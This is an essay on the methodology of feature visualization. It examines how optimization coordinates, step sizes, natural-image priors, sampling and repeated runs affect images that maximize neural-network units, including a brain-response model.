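After 20 steps, one picture has strong fine detail and the other has almost none, so a viewer could easily conclude that they show different units. After 1,000 steps, the pictures are nearly identical. In the original coordinates, the fine wave also appears before the coarse one. This fits a remark in *Feature Visualization* that long unregularized runs tend to reveal some of what a neuron detects, though high-frequency patterns still dominate.

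The figures in the table are for plain gradient steps. Adam divides each coordinate's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so both coordinates initially move about equally far. The fine wave then moves about as far as the coarse one in the original coordinates and about a tenth as far in the scaled ones.

Scaling the coordinates only delays fine patterns, which still form if the gradient pushes towards them for long enough. Blurring the image after every step keeps removing fine patterns, so it changes the image the run converges to.

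### Faster ascent or different maxima

With several peaks, the path can determine the destination. Suppose the two waves interfere, so that the activation loses an amount cf when both are present:

a(c, f) = c − c²/20 + 5f − f²/4 − cf

If neither strength can be negative, this function has two local maxima, a purely coarse image (c = 10, f = 0) with an activation of 5 and a purely fine image (c = 0, f = 10) with an activation of 25. Starting from zero, a run with steps of size 1 in the original coordinates quickly raises f, which then suppresses c, and the run ends at the fine image. In the scaled coordinates, c grows first and the run ends at the coarse image. More steps would not make the two runs reach the same image. The coarse image may be easier for a person to interpret, but its activation is a fifth as high.

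Olah and colleagues found that preconditioning made images of real networks' features look much better and develop faster, but they could not tell whether it only sped up the ascent or also led to different maxima. Optimization seemed to keep improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that ordinary runs had not converged and were just moving slowly. But preconditioning also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with all other regularizers switched off, which suggests that it selects different maxima.

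The second observation is weaker evidence of a different maximum than it appears. The single-peak function also gives less fine detail in scaled coordinates after 20 or 100 steps, although it has no other maximum to reach. Less noise would be good evidence only if the runs had converged, and the first observation suggests that they had not. But a slow run might also be climbing toward a different maximum, so the first observation doesn't rule one out. The researchers add that the other settings make a fair comparison difficult. For instance, a learning rate of 0.05 moves the image by different amounts in different coordinates.

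Later work has mostly repeated the explanation without separating its two parts. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* lists easier optimization and altered basins of attraction as separate reasons coordinates matter. Zhu and Cangelosi write that Fourier coordinates "potentially" alter the basins, but they used 1,000 steps for every visualization, so their images can't show what a longer run would have produced. *Feature Accentuation* optimized the same objective in pixels and in Fourier coordinates, and the pixel version tended towards adversarial noise, which is compatible with both explanations.

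*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports that high frequencies "eventually come through" in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, despite Fourier coordinates. This is some evidence that Fourier coordinates delay high frequencies rather than prevent them. A more direct test would be to take a finished Fourier image and continue optimizing its pixels directly, with the same objective and small steps. If the image was already at a local maximum, it should hardly change. If it fills with fine patterns while the activation rises, the Fourier run stopped before reaching one.

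Images that look very different can contain the same information about the unit. *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2020) tested a method that infers the objective a visualization was optimized for. Switching between pixels and two kinds of Fourier coordinates noticeably changed image quality, but the method recovered the objectives equally well.

### How far a run can travel

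*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing networks with adversarial examples, states that the number of steps needed is generally inversely proportional to the step size. This rule fails when steps are too large. In the single-peak function with the original coordinates, each step of size η multiplies the fine wave's distance from its peak by 1 − 0.5η. When η is above 4, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the peak and lands farther away. In the scaled coordinates, η can be as large as 20 because the fine wave no longer sets the limit. Preconditioning can therefore speed up the coarse parts of an image by allowing larger steps.

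The step size alone doesn't determine how much the image changes, because programs treat gradients differently. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, visualized networks that control simulated robot arms. They started from random noise and took 20 steps of size 0.1, dividing each gradient by its norm, so the steps have a combined length of at most 2. The robots' camera images have 64 by 64 pixels and three colours, or 12,288 numbers. A change of length 2 spread evenly over them alters each number by 2/√12,288 = 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than five grey levels. This would be hard to see without stretching the contrast for display, unless the change were concentrated in a small area.

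The program also blurred the image before every step, so blurring probably removed much more of the starting noise than the gradient did. Such a picture shows the direction in which the activation first rises. This may be enough for units in the first two layers, which respond to fairly simple patterns. Dai and colleagues saw edge detectors in the first layer. In the second layer of agents trained with randomly varied colours and textures, they saw patterns resembling the red target that the robot had to reach. But the picture for one first-layer filter was almost black, even though switching that filter off reduced the agent's success rate from 81% to 72%. The researchers concluded that activation maximization can't properly show how important a filter is.

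*CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a reimplementation from about 2021, also used steps of 0.1 but divided the gradient by its standard deviation. Each step therefore changes a typical pixel value by 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 13 grey levels. That is more than the whole run of Dai and colleagues could change the average pixel.

The reimplementation used only ten steps, ordinary pixels and no regularizer beyond keeping values in range. Its author visualized one channel in a middle layer of VGG-19, compared the result with the picture in OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of visualizations, and described the two as "not identical, but clearly the same feature". This modestly supports a content claim, since the motif did not depend on thousands of steps or special coordinates. But the comparison covered only one channel, and the author judged the match by eye with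 the reference picture at hand.

### When the image has settled

A rising activation curve shows that the steps are working, but the image can still be changing even when the curve is nearly flat. In the scaled version of the single-peak example, the activation after 300 steps is 28.8, or 96% of its maximum of 30, but the fine wave is at 7.8 and will grow by another 29%. Close to a smooth peak, the activation's shortfall from its maximum is proportional to the square of the image's distance from the peak, so the activation levels off before the image does. If the unit also has an invariance, the image can drift along it with almost no change in activation.

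It is therefore better to track the image as well as the activation. *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG* (2021), which applied activation maximization to a network for electrical recordings of the brain, stopped at 400 steps because further steps changed the optimized input little. Tausani and colleagues tracked both the activation and the image's pixel distance from a reference image, and on average both levelled off. Yet in the searches that stretched an ordinary ResNet-50's images in pixel space, 87% of runs reached the limit of 500 rounds without meeting the early-stopping rule, which required most of the current images to activate the unit at least as strongly as the best training photograph. An image can also keep changing while its distance from a single reference stays constant. Comparing snapshots from different steps with each other would detect this.

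*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends doubling the number of steps to see whether the result improves. For a visualization, the researcher should also compare the images from the two runs. In the single-peak example with scaled coordinates, going from 20 steps to 40 nearly doubles the fine wave, while going from 1,000 to 2,000 hardly changes it.

Controlled sweeps of these settings are rare, but *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* includes one from 2026. The researchers combined four Adam learning rates, from 0.001 to 0.1, with 100, 200, 1,000 and 2,000 steps, for two ordinary channels and two sparse-autoencoder features. They optimized Stable Diffusion's compressed version of the image, in which most values normally lie between −3 and 3. The learning rate times the number of steps roughly limits how far Adam can move each value, and this limit explains much of what they saw.

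| Rate and number of steps | Rough limit on movement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 100–200 steps | 0.1–0.2 | Had not converged |
| 0.05, 100 steps | 5 | Clear hills and trees, flowers or strokes, depending on the unit |
| 0.01, 1,000 steps | 10 | Also coherent for the channel with hills and trees |
| 0.05–0.1, 1,000–2,000 steps | 50–200 | Visible high-frequency artifacts |

The researchers write that the higher rates converged within 100 steps and that longer runs caused "over-optimization". But longer runs should not have filled the image with artifacts if it had already reached a maximum, so apparently only its recognizable content had converged. Stopping at 100 steps acts as a regularizer and keeps the image closer to its start. This matters because each run began from an image that the model had generated with the target unit artificially strengthened. The researchers judged the results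 by eye, so the sweep shows which settings give clear pictures of these four units, but not whether those pictures are the best evidence of what activates them.

*FAME* (2026) reports a similar sweep for heat maps that show which parts of a photograph influenced a network's decision. The maps became stable between about 75 and 200 steps, and steps beyond 300 mainly added activation in the background. Very large step sizes sometimes added noise there but didn't change the main highlighted regions. Images optimized from noise may not be as stable, because a heat map only has to locate something in an existing photograph.

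The 2025 thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* suggests that sensitivity also depends on the network. Its experiments on classifiers of ordinary photographs used learning rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and ran for 2,000 steps, by which point the loss had levelled off. The images were broadly stable across the weight decay and regularization values tested.

However, a further run with 10,000 steps gave images with richer detail and colour, including whole and sliced lemons. The images in that run were also larger, at 768 pixels on each side instead of 224, so the extra steps may not be the cause.

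For a classifier of chest X-rays, the images varied greatly with the learning rate, weight decay and random shifts, and were hard to interpret at any setting. Some of that variation may not come from the settings, since the thesis's repeated runs with identical settings also differed somewhat. A sweep with one run per setting can't separate the effect of the settings from the variation between runs. Several runs at each setting would show whether changing the step size alters the image more than rerunning the program does.

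## Constraints taken from real images

Blurs and penalties are crude constraints because they reduce "looks natural" to simple rules about pixels. A natural-image prior derives the constraint from photographs instead. The researcher then has to choose the photographs and how to use them, rather than settings such as the width of a blur. The results are usually easier to recognize, but the prior can add things to the picture that the unit doesn't respond to.

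### Searching among a generator's images

XDream, the gradient-free program described earlier, searches among the codes that a trained image generator turns into images. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched such codes with gradients. Their generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the 4,096 activations they produce in CaffeNet's layer fc6. If y is the code and G(y) is the generated image, their program maximizes

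a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

and keeps every number in the code within a range based on real photographs. Many of the results look almost real, such as a single table lamp in the middle of the picture.

The generator is partly responsible for that layout. Generators that used codes from convolutional layers filled the images with repeated fragments, while those that used fc6 codes produced coherent objects. The researchers suggest this is because each number in an fc6 code represents the whole image, whereas each number in a convolutional code represents one small region. They chose the learning rate, the number of steps and λ by trying random combinations and keeping those that produced the best-looking images. They also found no correlation between how recognizable an image was and how strongly it activated its unit, so choosing settings by appearance doesn't favour stronger activation.

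In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues raise the main objection to such priors, that a visible feature may come from the generator, the network or both. The 2016 paper had argued that if a picture made for the "lawn mower" output contains grass, we can be more confident that the output responds to grass. The generator can make this inference wrong. Suppose a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns takes a single number y as its code and draws a mower of strength y and grass of strength 0.8y. If the output responds only to the mower, raising y from 0 to 5 raises the activation to 5 and also adds grass of strength 4. Erasing the grass and measuring the activation again would show that the grass had no effect.

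Nguyen and colleagues tested the objection by training three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and altered copies of those 1,000 classes. The copied photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged for one network, had their colour channels swapped for another, and were blurred for the third. The researchers then used the same generator to visualize every class output. The images for altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail, while those for ordinary classes often showed coherent, natural-looking objects. The generator had learned only from ordinary photographs, so these differences must come from the networks. This is good evidence that the generator can reveal when units respond to these three kinds of unnatural image, but not that it can draw everything a unit might respond to, such as the fine noise that plain gradient ascent finds.

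The survey also describes a case in which a photograph settled whether the generator was responsible for what a visualization showed. A search for images that a captioning network would describe as "A bird is sitting on a branch" produced branches without birds. The generator might have failed to draw the birds, but when the researchers erased the bird from a real photograph, without using a generator, the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

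The 2016 generator produced poor images of human and animal faces, so a missing face is weak evidence that a unit does not respond to faces. Image quality was also lower for GoogLeNet, and lower still for ResNet-50, both of which differ more from CaffeNet. Differences between images from different networks may therefore partly reflect how well the generator suits each network.

### Fixing the strength of every wave

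*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* avoids generators because of this objection. Its method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of Fourier waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks lie). MACO fixes every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and optimizes only the phases. These averages are all it takes from photographs. The fixed magnitudes keep fine patterns from growing beyond their usual strength, and the image can still show recognizable things because people recognize objects mainly by phase.

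A linear unit shows what the constraint can hide. Its activation is

a = Σₖ rₖ|wₖ| cos(φₖ − θₖ)

where rₖ and φₖ are the magnitude and phase of wave k in the image, and |wₖ| and θₖ are those of the unit's weights. With rₖ fixed, the activation is highest when every φₖ equals θₖ, whatever the size of |wₖ|. A unit with a weight of 3 for a coarse wave and 1 for a fine one gets the same picture as a unit with weights of 1 and 3, provided the phases agree. The picture shows where light and dark should lie, but not how much the unit depends on fine detail. The paper itself acknowledges that an informative visualization may need to depart from the magnitudes of natural images.

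The researchers compared MACO with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization* on 500 class outputs in each of three modern classifiers. One measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the activations that two sets of images produce in another network and is lower for more similar sets. The distances from real photographs were 231, 242 and 313 for MACO and 250, 258 and 318 for the Fourier method. The difference was larger when the researchers showed the images to six other classifiers. Depending on the pair of networks, these recognized 48% to 97% of MACO's images and 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. MACO also did better in a prediction test with 174 people.

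Fixing the magnitudes removes the need for a penalty weight, but other settings still have to be chosen. MACO takes 256 steps at a learning rate of 1.0, and at each step it takes a random crop about a quarter of the image's size and adds noise. The researchers removed the cropping and noise for one of the classifiers, FlexiViT.

| Version | Activation of the class output | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 5.05 | 208 |
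| MACO with noise only | 8.18 | 299 |
| MACO with neither | 11.7 | 325 |
| Fourier method with random changes | 3.22 | 259 |
| Fourier method without them | 12.4 | 313 |

Without crops and noise, MACO's images activated the output more than twice as strongly as the corresponding Fourier images but had a slightly worse FID. MACO still scored slightly better on another measure of realism. Much of the natural appearance therefore comes from the crops and noise rather than the fixed magnitudes.

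### Matching photographs inside the network

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaced activation maximization altogether. To visualize a class output, the method takes 50 random training photographs of the class. For each channel in several layers, it sorts each photograph's activations from lowest to highest and averages the sorted lists across photographs. It then adjusts an image, starting from noise, until the image's sorted activations match those averages.

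Suppose a channel that detects eyes has four positions, and the averaged list is (0, 0, 1, 5). An image with eyes everywhere gives (5, 5, 5, 5), and its mean squared difference from the list is (25 + 25 + 16 + 0)/4 = 16.5. An image with one clear eye and one faint one can match the list exactly, wherever the eyes are. Matching the list therefore discourages the repeated motifs that maximization produces, without determining where features appear.

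However, the basic method never uses the class output's own weights. Replacing them with random numbers would give the same picture, because the class enters only through the labels of the photographs. A picture for "candle" shows how the earlier layers respond to photographs of candles. Görgün and colleagues tested separately whether the finished images activate the intended class output by classifying them.

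| Images for ResNet-50 | Assigned to the intended class by ResNet-50 | Recognized by CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| Real photographs | Not reported | 69.1% |

VITAL also did better in two studies with 58 and 42 people. In the 42-person study, participants answered 95% of questions about hidden units correctly with VITAL's images and 89% with MACO's.

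The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MACO. Its figure of 29.4% is for images 224 pixels wide, and it fell to 2.1% at 1,024 pixels, so image size alone can change the result greatly. For 90 hidden units, MACO's images also produced lower activations on average than the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. That is odd for a method that maximizes activation, so the settings may have suited it poorly.

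In VITAL, the choice of reference photographs is a setting. When the researchers added 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set, CLIP's recognition rate fell from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended class, so its classifications did not reveal the contamination. The number of photographs mattered less. CLIP recognized 57.6% of the images with five references and 65.7% with 100. The scores combine three seeds per class, so they don't show how much the images varied between seeds.

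For a hidden unit, VITAL uses the image patches that activate the unit most. It also weights each earlier activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so here the unit does influence the optimization. This weighting can change what a picture seems to show. For the class output "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the weighted picture concentrated on the cap, while the unweighted one also showed the stem. Someone who saw only the unweighted picture might conclude that the output responds to stems.

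### Sampling instead of maximizing

The highest point of a distribution can be quite unlike a typical sample from it. Suppose an image consists of n independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable single image has every number at 0, but typical images lie about √n away from it. With n = 100, the chance of drawing an image less than half that far from the peak is below one in a million. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this argument against showing a single optimized image. They propose to sample images from

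q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βs(x))

where p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images, s(x) is the unit's activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. The symbol ∝ means that we divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to one.

For an invented unit and three kinds of image, the formula gives these shares:

| Kind of image | Natural share p | Activation s | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
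|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated scene | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.16 |
| Tennis court | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Close-up of a tennis ball | 0.01 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

At β = 1, the three products are 0.90, 0.09e = 0.245 and 0.01e³ = 0.201. We divide each by their sum, 1.345. Activation maximization would show only the ball, whereas four samples would miss it about half the time at β = 1 and less than 1% of the time at β = 2. A paper should therefore report β. It should also report the mean activation of the samples (here 0.63 at β = 1 and 2.28 at β = 2), because halving the unit of activation has the same effect as doubling β.

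The choice of p matters just as much. If tennis balls made up 0.1% of the natural images instead of 1%, with unrelated scenes replacing the missing ones, their share at β = 2 would fall from 72% to 20%.

The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes an earlier version of this idea. Each step moves the image by ε₁ times the gradient of the unit's log-probability plus ε₂ times the gradient of log p(x), then adds random noise. Without the noise, the procedure climbs to a peak. With small steps and noise of variance 2ε₂, a long run samples images in proportion to q, where s is the unit's log-probability and β = ε₁/ε₂.

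Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with a given mean activation, q is the closest to p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. They compare q with a hard threshold, which keeps only images whose activation exceeds some value. In the tennis example, a threshold of 0.9 keeps courts and balls, giving a mean activation of 1.2 and a divergence of log 10 = 2.30. Sampling with β = log 4 gives the same mean activation and a divergence of 1.02, but 47% of the samples are unrelated scenes that don't activate the unit. The researchers call closeness to p "interpretability", but the theorem doesn't show that people would find images from a closer distribution easier to understand.

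They also prove that q changes smoothly with β, while a threshold can cause sudden jumps. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.1 removes every tennis court, which made up 90% of the retained images. This stability result concerns thresholds, so it doesn't guarantee that two small sets of samples from different seeds will look alike.

To check the theory, the researchers used two-dimensional points drawn from four Gaussian clusters, where they could calculate p directly. When they raised the target mean activation from 6 to 6.08, the thresholded distribution changed by 0.032 and q by 0.015, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This supports the predictions in a simple case, but the test used no trained network or images.

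For real images, the researchers used a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise, and pushed each step towards higher activation. They prove that an ideal version of this procedure samples exactly from q, but the ideal push depends on probabilities that nobody can calculate for real images. Their program EnergyDPS approximates that push with the activation's gradient, computed for the model's current guess at the finished image. It also switches the push off when the activation exceeds a chosen cap.

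They applied EnergyDPS to 100 features extracted from DINOv3, an image model, with a variant of a sparse autoencoder. Four people who didn't know which method had made the images rated how clearly each set of four showed a shared concept, from 1 to 4. Their scores average 2.88 for EnergyDPS and 2.02 for MACO. The paper's main results give 2.92 and 1.92, which match the averages for only three of the four raters. One rater scored the methods almost equally, at 2.90 and 2.77, while another gave 3.57 and 1.02. The paper also describes its MACO baseline as optimizing pixels directly, which is puzzling because the original method optimizes phases. The result is encouraging for EnergyDPS, but it may not be a comparison with the 2023 method.

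EnergyDPS also had better automatic image-quality scores, but these are weak evidence about the features. When the researchers substituted a diffusion model trained only on faces, both scores fell but stayed above MACO's. A prior trained only on faces can hardly be a good guide to the features of a general image model, so a high image-quality score doesn't support a claim about a feature's content.

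For one feature the researchers examined, samples with low activation showed green courts and painted lines, while samples with high activation showed a tennis ball. A report that included only the high-activation samples would have missed the courts. For another feature, the researchers added a second goal of matching a caption that described a shark. Activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 across four images, but their content changed greatly as they came to match the caption. The researchers present this as a warning against adding such a goal. It also shows that images with very different content can activate the feature about equally, so the prior can determine much of what a viewer sees.

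### Prompts for language models

The same trade-off appears with text. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, searched for 12-token prompts that strongly activate a chosen unit (a token is a word or part of one). They subtracted a penalty for text to which the language model assigned low probability, and tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 10 within each run. For one neuron in the model Pythia-12B, they ran the search from 60 random starting prompts. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 among reasonably fluent prompts. Prompts with activations above 5 almost always contained phrases such as "for example", while many other kinds of prompt produced activations up to 5. A researcher who ran the search only once could have missed the neuron's strongest response.

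## Repeated runs on a brain-response model and an image classifier

In recent work, Bladon and Bent ran the same optimization several times on a model that predicts brain activity, and Gianluca Carloni did the same with image classifiers in the 2025 thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning*. They deliberately changed no settings between runs, except the seed in one of the two works. Both report that runs can differ even with the same seed, so the seed does not account for all the variation.

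### Seven brain regions, five seeds each

The brain-response model is TRIBE v2, which d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*. It predicts functional MRI (fMRI) signals, which track blood oxygen and rise with brain activity, at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. V-JEPA 2, a separate network trained on video, converts video into features that TRIBE v2 uses to predict the brain's response. Bladon and Bent froze both networks and optimized a still image, which they presented as a video of 64 identical frames.

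The unit here is a whole brain region, whose activation is the average prediction over its points. The program minimized

L = −ā(target) + ā(elsewhere) + 0.001·‖S‖²

where ā(target) is the average over the region, ā(elsewhere) is the average over the rest of the cortex, and S holds the image's Fourier coefficients. Bladon and Bent added the second term because images optimized for the target alone tended to excite many regions at once.

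For every region, they used five seeds, 3,000 steps and greyscale images in Fourier coordinates. Each image was 256 by 256 pixels with a 64 by 64 grid of frequencies, so the finest wave the program could adjust repeated every 8 pixels. They do not report the optimizer, the step size or how the seed determined the starting image, so nobody could repeat the runs exactly from the paper alone.

| Region | Known to respond to | What the images showed | Highest activation in five runs |
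|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | Small edges | Dense fields of small edges and swirls | 0.155 |
| V2 | Contours and textures | Much the same, with a few more junctions | 0.138 |
| V3 | Contours and textures | Similar patterns on a larger scale | 0.179 |
| V4 | Curves, parts of shapes, colour | Curves two to three times the scale of V1's | 0.292 |
| MT (middle temporal area) | Motion | Radial or diagonal streaks | 0.490 |
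| FFA (fusiform face area) | Faces | Eyes, noses, mouths and jaws | 0.339 |
| PPA (parahippocampal place area) | Scenes and buildings | Parallel straight lines | 0.266 |

The activations are in units of roughly one standard deviation of the fMRI signal, with zero as the average.

Subtracting the activity elsewhere discourages images that excite the brain in general, but does little to stop an image from exciting one neighbouring region. V4 has 180 of the roughly 20,200 points outside V3. If an image for V3 raises the prediction at every V4 point by 0.25, the loss rises by only about 0.002 (0.25 × 180/20,200). This probably helps explain why the V3 image activated V4 more strongly than V3.

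V2 also has this problem, although Bladon and Bent name only V3. In their figures, the V2 image produced 0.138 in V2 and 0.158 in V1, which is slightly more than V1's own image produced in V1. Either all five V1 runs missed a stronger image, or the subtraction made the program trade some activation in V1 for lower activation in the rest of the cortex.

### What the runs shared

For the last three regions in the table, the description fits all the published images. Every FFA image has parts of a face, every MT image has streaks and every PPA image has straight lines. The arrangement of these elements varies, and some faces are much clearer than others. Bladon and Bent write that individual images for V1 and V2 cannot always be told apart.

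The varying layout of the faces probably reveals little about the face area. d'Ascoli and colleagues average V-JEPA 2's features over all patches of the image before TRIBE v2 receives them, which discards information about position. An eye on the left should therefore have almost the same effect on the model's predictions as an eye on the right. Consistent with this, Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, found that the model's predictions for V1 lacked the human pattern, in which each half of V1 responds to the opposite side of the visual field. Some variation between restarts thus results from the averaging, which the model's designers used to save memory.

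A model that keeps the positions of features, instead of averaging over them, gives a different result. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, used such a model to predict fMRI responses from an image classifier's features. When they optimized images for small volumes of tissue in V2, high-contrast patches appeared in the part of the image expected from the tissue's location in the brain.

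The streaks for MT surprised Bladon and Bent, because MT responds to motion and their program could produce only still images. They compare the streaks to long-exposure photographs and suggest that the model detects signs of motion in a still image, as people do in a photograph of a speeding car. Strawa's audit makes this more plausible. Of the 1% of points whose response to moving dots most exceeded their response to still ones, 22% were in MT and an adjoining area, which together cover only 0.42% of the cortex. But the audit didn't use streaks, and getting streaks from five seeds cannot show whether the model responds to them as signs of motion or just as long edges. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that they would need to optimize moving images to separate a response to motion from a response to its still traces.

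The runs for PPA agreed most closely, but Bladon and Bent are least willing to interpret these images. The images contain straight lines, which are common in buildings, but they don't look like buildings or scenes. The agreement between runs supports the claim that straight lines activate the model's place area, but not the stronger claim that the images depict places.

### Resolution, colour and the choice of loss

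Bladon and Bent also varied three settings for the face area. In one comparison, the program either worked at full resolution from the start or began with a 64 by 64 grid and moved to 128 and then 256. The coarse-to-fine schedule raised their selectivity ratio from 3.59 to 13.33. They suggest that the overall structure forms before fine texture becomes available.

The ratio may exaggerate the improvement. It divides the face area's activation by the average over the other regions, which can be close to zero. If the face area's activation was about 0.34 under both schedules, the average elsewhere fell from 0.095 to 0.026. The difference between the two then grew by only 28%, from 0.245 to 0.314, while the ratio nearly quadrupled.

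The ratio is unstable. The main FFA image's activations in the other six regions range from −0.147 to 0.189 and average 0.006, which gives a ratio of about 55. If its activation in MT had been 0.15 instead of 0.189, the image would have been slightly more selective, but the average would have been slightly negative and the ratio about −1,000. Bladon and Bent tried the coarse-to-fine schedule in greyscale, but it was not clearly better than staying on the 64 by 64 grid, so they used the simpler fixed grid for their main results.

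The activation was almost the same in colour (0.343) and greyscale (0.339), but the colour image had a pink and teal tint and more fine texture over the face. Bladon and Bent conclude that the texture supplied part of the activation and that the greyscale figure is therefore a better measure of the response to a face. They do not report testing this, which they could have done by blurring the texture or removing the colour and measuring the activation again. A result still near 0.34 would have suggested that the texture contributed little. The difference of 0.004 could also be chance, since activations varied between restarts with identical settings.

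Changing the loss had a larger effect. In an earlier experiment, Bladon and Bent penalized activity only in V4 and MT, the two regions that the face images excited most. MT's activation fell from 0.19 to 0.05, but the face area's also fell, from 0.339 to 0.289. The same run gave the other regions a smaller weight in the loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing which regions to penalize.

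### Comparison with one photograph

The optimized FFA image produced an activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing and −0.020 for random noise. Bladon and Bent presented both the photograph and the optimized image in greyscale as 64 identical frames, so differences in format do not explain the gap between them. However, they compared the best of five optimized images with a single photograph, and they offer the comparison only as a rough indication of scale.

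They also write that such images produce stronger responses than any natural image, but one photograph is not enough to establish that. In *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026) report that the middle 95% of TRIBE v2's predictions for a 52-second colour video with sound lay between about −0.35 and 0.54. Both 0.339 and MT's 0.490 fall inside that range. The comparison is loose, because an average over a whole region normally varies less than predictions at single points, and the video had motion and sound. But some ordinary images could still activate the model's face area as strongly as the optimized one.

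A fairer comparison would use the photograph from a large collection that produces the strongest response. *In Silico Mapping of Visual Categorical Selectivity Across the Whole Brain* (2025) searches large image datasets for the pictures that most activate each brain area in a model, and also generates new ones.

### The strongest image and the clearest one

The main figure in Bladon and Bent's paper has 35 panels, one for each combination of region and seed. In the FFA column, they replaced one run's image with the clearest face their program had ever produced. They disclose this in the caption but do not show the original image or report how many runs they chose the replacement from.

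The number of runs matters because a rare result becomes easy to find with enough attempts. If 5% of runs produced a clear face, the chance of getting at least one would be 23% with five runs and 92% with 50. The replacement shows that the program can produce a clear face, but not how often. The evidence that face parts appear regularly comes from the other four panels and the written statement that all the runs had them.

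The clearest face was not the image with the highest activation in its column. Bladon and Bent conclude that activation does not reliably predict how easily a person can interpret an image, and recommend choosing representative images by inspection. Nguyen and colleagues also found no correlation between recognizability and activation in their 2016 work with an image generator.

Choosing images by inspection is reasonable for an illustration, but it can hide responses that look like failures, as can the settings that Yosinski and colleagues chose for the gorillas. Bladon and Bent want to know whether TRIBE v2 has learned that the face area responds to faces, and picking the most face-like of several images assumes that it has.

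Bladon and Bent rank the runs in their tables by activation alone, which leaves out the rest of the loss. A run with an activation of 0.35 in the target region and 0.10 elsewhere would rank above one with 0.33 and 0.02, although the second is the better solution (subtracting the activation elsewhere gives 0.31 against 0.25, before the small penalty on S).

Researchers can also favour clear images through the settings they choose before a run. Shinkle and Lescroart normally started from a plain grey image. For images of single small volumes of tissue, they started from black with a little noise and decorrelated the colours, because this separated the content more clearly from the background. They then showed a set of images to people in a scanner, which most studies of this kind do not do. In both participants in the main test, four of five regions responded more to images made for them than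 to images made for other regions, but the difference was statistically significant in three regions for one participant and only one for the other. This test used images for whole regions, and Shinkle and Lescroart leave open whether the changes that made the single-volume images clearer affect real brain responses.

### Why the same seed can lead to different images

Bladon and Bent report that runs with identical seeds diverged, which they attribute to half-precision arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU). Half precision stores each number in 16 bits, which gives about three significant decimal digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, between 2,048 and 4,096 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 after rounding, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two 1s together first gives a total of 2,050.

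A GPU splits long sums among many small processors and then combines the partial results. If it combines them in the order the processors finish, the total can change from run to run. Setting a seed does not prevent this, because it fixes only the random numbers the program draws.

Low precision makes these differences larger but doesn't create them alone. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six text-to-image programs. When they repeated a run exactly, the image was identical down to the last bit, even in 16-bit and 8-bit formats. The image usually changed if they kept the prompt and seed but generated it alongside others or on a different type of GPU. Nasirzadeh Orang and While, who only needed TRIBE v2's predictions, likewise describe the model as deterministic.

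Activation maximization also needs gradients, which are a likely reason that repeated runs differ. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, documents the problem in *Reproducibility* (2026). V-JEPA 2 relies on attention, an operation that combines information from different patches and moments. PyTorch's faster versions of attention compute the same output from the same input every time, but they may compute different gradients unless the user requests deterministic ones. Bladon and Bent do not report which version they used. Convolutional networks can have a similar problem, because PyTorch may time several algorithms at the start of a run and choose a different one in the next run.

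The effect of a small rounding difference depends on where the run is. In the two-peak function from the first section, the border between the basins is at −0.25, so small steps take runs at −0.2501 and −0.2499 to different peaks. Near a single smooth peak, small steps shrink the difference until it disappears. Along an invariance, the steps neither shrink nor enlarge the difference, so it remains. Small increases can also compound over thousands of steps. If each step enlarges a difference by 1%, 1,000 steps multiply it by about 21,000.

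Adam can enlarge small differences on the first step, because it scales that step in each coordinate to about the learning rate, however small the gradient is. If rounding changes a gradient from 0.000001 to −0.000001, the coordinate moves just as far in the opposite direction.

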